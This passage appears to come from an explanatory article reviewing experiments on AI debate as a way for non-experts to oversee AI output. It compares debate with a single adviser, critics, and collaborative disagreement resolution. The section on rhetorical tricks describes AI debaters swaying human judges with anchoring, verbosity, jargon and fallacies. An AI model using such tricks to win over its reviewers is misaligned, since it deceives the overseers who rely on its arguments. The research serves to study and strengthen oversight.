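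Guessing between two statements gives 50%, so the group that read debates started unusually low. About half of its members held the wrong general belief, because the researchers balanced the groups by the beliefs people already had. Someone who thinks that nobody has built an exascale computer will tend to pick the wrong statement about Frontier. But the other groups also included many people with the wrong belief and started at 50–52%, so this one probably started low partly by chance. That may exaggerate the gain, since people who guessed wrong the first time can guess differently the second time. The final 57.6% is also not far above chance. With 92 judges, the margin of error runs from about 47% to 67%.

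Two of the other groups also read debates and answered again before discussing them. Adding up the counts for all three groups gives a better estimate of the effect. The last two columns of the table show how often people changed their answer.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Changed a wrong answer | Changed a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, right general belief | 181 | 65% | 70% | 38% | 12% |
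| Debate, wrong general belief | 143 | 28% | 44% | 33% | 28% |
| *Debate, everyone* | *324* | *48%* | *59%* | *35%* | *16%* |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51% | 49% | 41% | 44% |

On this larger count, the gain is about 10 percentage points instead of 16, but the final accuracy is clearly above chance. People who read a debate were about twice as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one, while people who talked to a single adviser gave up both about equally often.

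The rows for the two kinds of general belief are less encouraging. People who started with the wrong belief improved the most, but mainly because they had so many wrong answers to change. They were only slightly more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, and after the debate they still did worse than chance. People with the right belief were three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one.

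The single adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 among the 92 who read a debate. In the debate experiments, more confident judges were somewhat more likely to be right. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or higher were right 74% of the time. An organisation could accept those verdicts and send the rest to an expert, but about a quarter of the verdicts it accepted would be wrong.

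Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the interval around 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, which includes chance.

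The ban on looking things up probably made debate less useful than it would be for a real reviewer. One debate concerned a US ban on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The honest side pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers since 1976, and the other side replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't really exist. A judge with a search engine could have settled that quickly. But few disputes about an AI-generated analysis depend on a fact as simple as whether Concorde flew. The researchers also wrote all the statements themselves and had no experts verify them.

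### Combining the verdicts of several judges

An organisation could ask several non-experts instead of one. Carro and colleagues estimated how well this would work by sorting their participants afterwards into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 62.5% of the groups after the debate. Weighted voting, which gives more weight to more confident people, was right in 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate.

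This is about what simple arithmetic predicts. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

For *p* = 0.59, this gives 63%. Weighting by confidence changed the result in only two of the 72 groups, too few to show that it improves on a simple vote.

In groups where most people held the right general belief, the weighted vote was right 86% of the time. Where most held the wrong one, it was right 44% of the time, so these judges were not accurate enough for a majority vote to help. An organisation that picks three managers with the same misconception would do worse than chance.

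Discussing the debate didn't clearly help judges. When they talked for three to ten minutes after reading it, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When a person discussed the debate with two AI systems, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

### Judges with strong opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as the topic because many people have strong views on it. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o, with access to reference sources, argued for and against each claim, and the judges could question both.

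Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views, debate was 15 percentage points ahead of a single adviser. Among sceptics it was only 4.7 points ahead, partly because they also improved with a single adviser, and that difference could be chance. The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage for debate of 4–10%.

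Consultancy did badly because judges mostly followed the adviser. They were right 84% of the time when the single adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood, based on the counts that Rahman and colleagues report. Outside an experiment, an AI system gives its own best answer, which is usually right more than half of the time. If people responded to it in the same way, they would match the 70% accuracy that judges reached with debate once the system was right about 70% of the time.

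But a reviewer has to notice wrong answers, and debate is better for that. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and judges pick the correct side 70% of the time after a debate, whichever side that is.

| | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims that judges accept | 125 | 60 |
| Correct claims that judges reject | 129 | 240 |
| Share of accepted claims that are wrong | 16% | 10% |

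Debate would cut the number of errors that get through by about half, but the judges would also reject 240 correct claims. An expert could then check the 380 rejected claims instead of all 1,000. That might be a reasonable use of the expert's time, although the figures come from only 68 people and an old model, GPT-4o.

### Rhetorical tricks

In theory, debate works because a lie is harder to defend than to refute. But a debater might also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four short detective stories. Two AI systems read each story and accused different suspects, one of whom was guilty. The judges saw only the debate, and the debaters weren't allowed to invent facts.

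In most of the debates, one side used one of four tricks:

- It kept returning to the facts it had stated first, to make them the frame for everything else.
- It said the same thing at greater length.
- It used legal or technical jargon.
- It used a logical fallacy, such as treating one event as the cause of another because it came first.

The guilty suspect's accuser used each trick in half of these debates and the innocent suspect's accuser used it in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of the tricks from the effect of arguing for the correct side. Each of the 369 judges read one debate. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

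The tricks seem to have helped only the second speaker. In debates without tricks, 71% of judges sided with the first speaker, compared with 67% when the first speaker used a trick and 50% when the second speaker used one. However, only 72 people judged the debates without tricks.

The researchers also selected the debates by their effect on six AI judges. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one judge moved towards the side with the trick and none moved away, and they rewrote the others until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks selected this way, not how much ordinary AI-written arguments mislead people. But developers who train debaters to win would also be selecting for whatever moves the judge, so the result is a reason to worry that trained debaters could mislead people too.

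People who said they were familiar with the trick used in their debate fell for it as often as everyone else. Experience judging debates didn't raise accuracy either. People who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for everyone else, though a difference of that size could be due to chance, given how many comparisons were made.

About 30% of the judges correctly identified afterwards which side had used a trick. They chose that side less often than the other judges did (48% versus 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. This makes sense because the honest side used tricks as often as the dishonest one. A reviewer who marks down every wordy or jargon-filled argument will also reject some good ones.

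The judges were right only about 52% of the time overall, and 51% of the time when neither side used a trick. They did better when the honest side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to an advantage of going first, but they kept the same speaking order throughout each story. Because there were only four stories, the two in which the honest side spoke first may have been easier to judge.

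The evidence judges relied on may matter more than their experience. Among judges who explained their verdict on a story about a stolen necklace, 34 relied on physical evidence, such as heel marks in the carpet, and 29 of them were right. Only 4 of the 16 who relied on something else were right. Several of the 16 had noticed the large pockets in a colonel's baggy suit, which showed only that he could have hidden the necklace. But in a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. So a rule such as "look for physical evidence" is not enough, because a judge has to know which evidence can settle the particular question.

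### When a critic helps

Experiments with AI judges give some idea of why debate works in some cases and not others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. One AI system proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The critic could agree with the solution, so this was closer to an independent review than to a debate with assigned sides.

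The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score compared with hearing only the proposer. The score averages how well the judge identified right solutions and how well it identified wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge did some of its own checking when its verdict was right.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain in score (points) | Checked, without a critic | Checked, with a critic |
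|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three cases, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that in these cases the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the last two cases, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism as if it were a witness's testimony. Because the two conditions were either both present or both absent in all five pairs of models, we can't tell which matters more. The gains also depend on the instructions, since a simpler prompt halved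 the gain for the larger Qwen models.

In the three successful cases, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's. An organisation could have got nearly the same result from the critic alone. The judge would add more if it caught the critic's mistakes, but here it mostly repeated the critic's opinion.

For a non-expert, the first condition is usually easy to meet, because a strong AI critic will judge most technical work better than they can. The second is harder. A programmer can run a counterexample to see whether the code fails, but someone who can't program has to trust the critic instead of the original system. That may still be an improvement if the critic is more reliable, but the person's approval adds nothing to the critic's judgment.

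Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. A reviewer with little time could therefore ask for one independent criticism and spend the remaining time checking it.

### When the two systems try to agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had AI systems work together instead of trying to win. Their method, collaborative disagreement resolution, starts with two systems that have given different answers:

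1. Each system reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step that explains why they disagree.
2. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other one.
3. The systems repeat this for up to five rounds, or until they agree.
4. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

On 620 difficult exam questions where the two systems had disagreed and one of them was right, AI judges scored about 20% without help, 49.2% on average after a standard debate, and 62.1% on average with this method. Judges who read two separate arguments, with no exchange between the systems, averaged 57.0%, so they did better on these questions than judges who read a standard debate.

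The judge contributed little to the improvement. The two systems reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in at least 99.5% of those cases. Trusting the better of the two systems would have given 64.6%, slightly more than the whole procedure. The method's advantage over debate disappeared with stronger judges.

Agreement between the systems can be very weak evidence. The figures that Jiang and colleagues give for each model's moves imply that GPT-4o gave up about 87% of its wrong answers and 86% of its right ones. Its agreement therefore adds almost no evidence, like that of the followers in Goldman's guru example. Kimi K2, in the other pair of models, was more selective, giving up 48% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones.

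When two AI systems argued and then agreed on these questions, their answer was wrong more than a third of the time, though readers of a report would probably find the agreement reassuring. The method also assumes that both systems are honestly looking for the truth. For a reviewer, the most useful result may be the crux of the disagreement, which the reviewer can send to an expert. Organisations that use the method should keep a record of the original disagreement as well as the final consensus.

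### Why AI judges are an uncertain stand-in for people

Researchers often use AI judges because they are cheap and because a weak model judging a strong one resembles a person judging a superhuman system. But human and AI judges can respond differently to the same debate. The effect of debate also varied among AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, barely changed that of several other models, and lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%.

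One reason is that AI judges start with many of the answers. Before any debate, they chose the right statement about 80% of the time, whereas people were close to chance, so debate had less room to improve the AI judges' accuracy. To make the models more like people, the researchers told some of them to hold a false belief, but to revise it if the arguments were good enough. A model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

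AI judges told to imitate people still perform differently from them. When Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the backgrounds and opinions of their human participants, the models reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models also differ from people because developers train them to answer questions directly, so weighing up a debate may be an unfamiliar task for them.

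AI judges can still be useful for finding problems to test on people. The tricks that Liu and colleagues had screened on AI judges moved human verdicts in the same direction. But the two conditions for a useful critic and the comparison between debate and disagreement resolution come entirely from tests with AI judges, so the same numbers may not apply to an insurer's managers.

### The least a judge must know

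A judge doesn't need to be able to produce the analysis or find its errors unaided. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people with no special knowledge of the technologies judged better after reading a few hundred words from each side. But they did well only if they started with a roughly correct understanding of the subject. Those who didn't were right 44% of the time after the debate. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as general education, so correcting the misunderstanding might not have closed the gap.

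In the clinic report, the corresponding general belief is about what a fall in admissions can prove. Suppose one AI system argues that the programme prevented 240 admissions, and another replies that patients who join after a bad year tend to improve anyway. A manager who knows that a comparison group could distinguish between the two explanations can ask whether the report has one. If the manager instead thinks that a large enough fall proves the programme worked, they will probably side with the first system, and a longer debate may not change their mind.

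The judge also has to be able to check the point that decides the dispute, or notice that an expert is needed to check it. It helps to be able to tell evidence that settles a question from evidence that merely fits one side.

An organisation can test whether someone knows enough by having them judge debates about claims whose truth it already knows. Job titles and confidence are poor guides. The test has to be fairly long, because someone who guesses will get at least 7 out of 10 debates right about 17% of the time. With 40 debates and a pass mark of 26, a guesser passes only 4% of the time, while someone who judges correctly 70% of the time passes about 80% of the time. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, so 40 debates would take about a working day.
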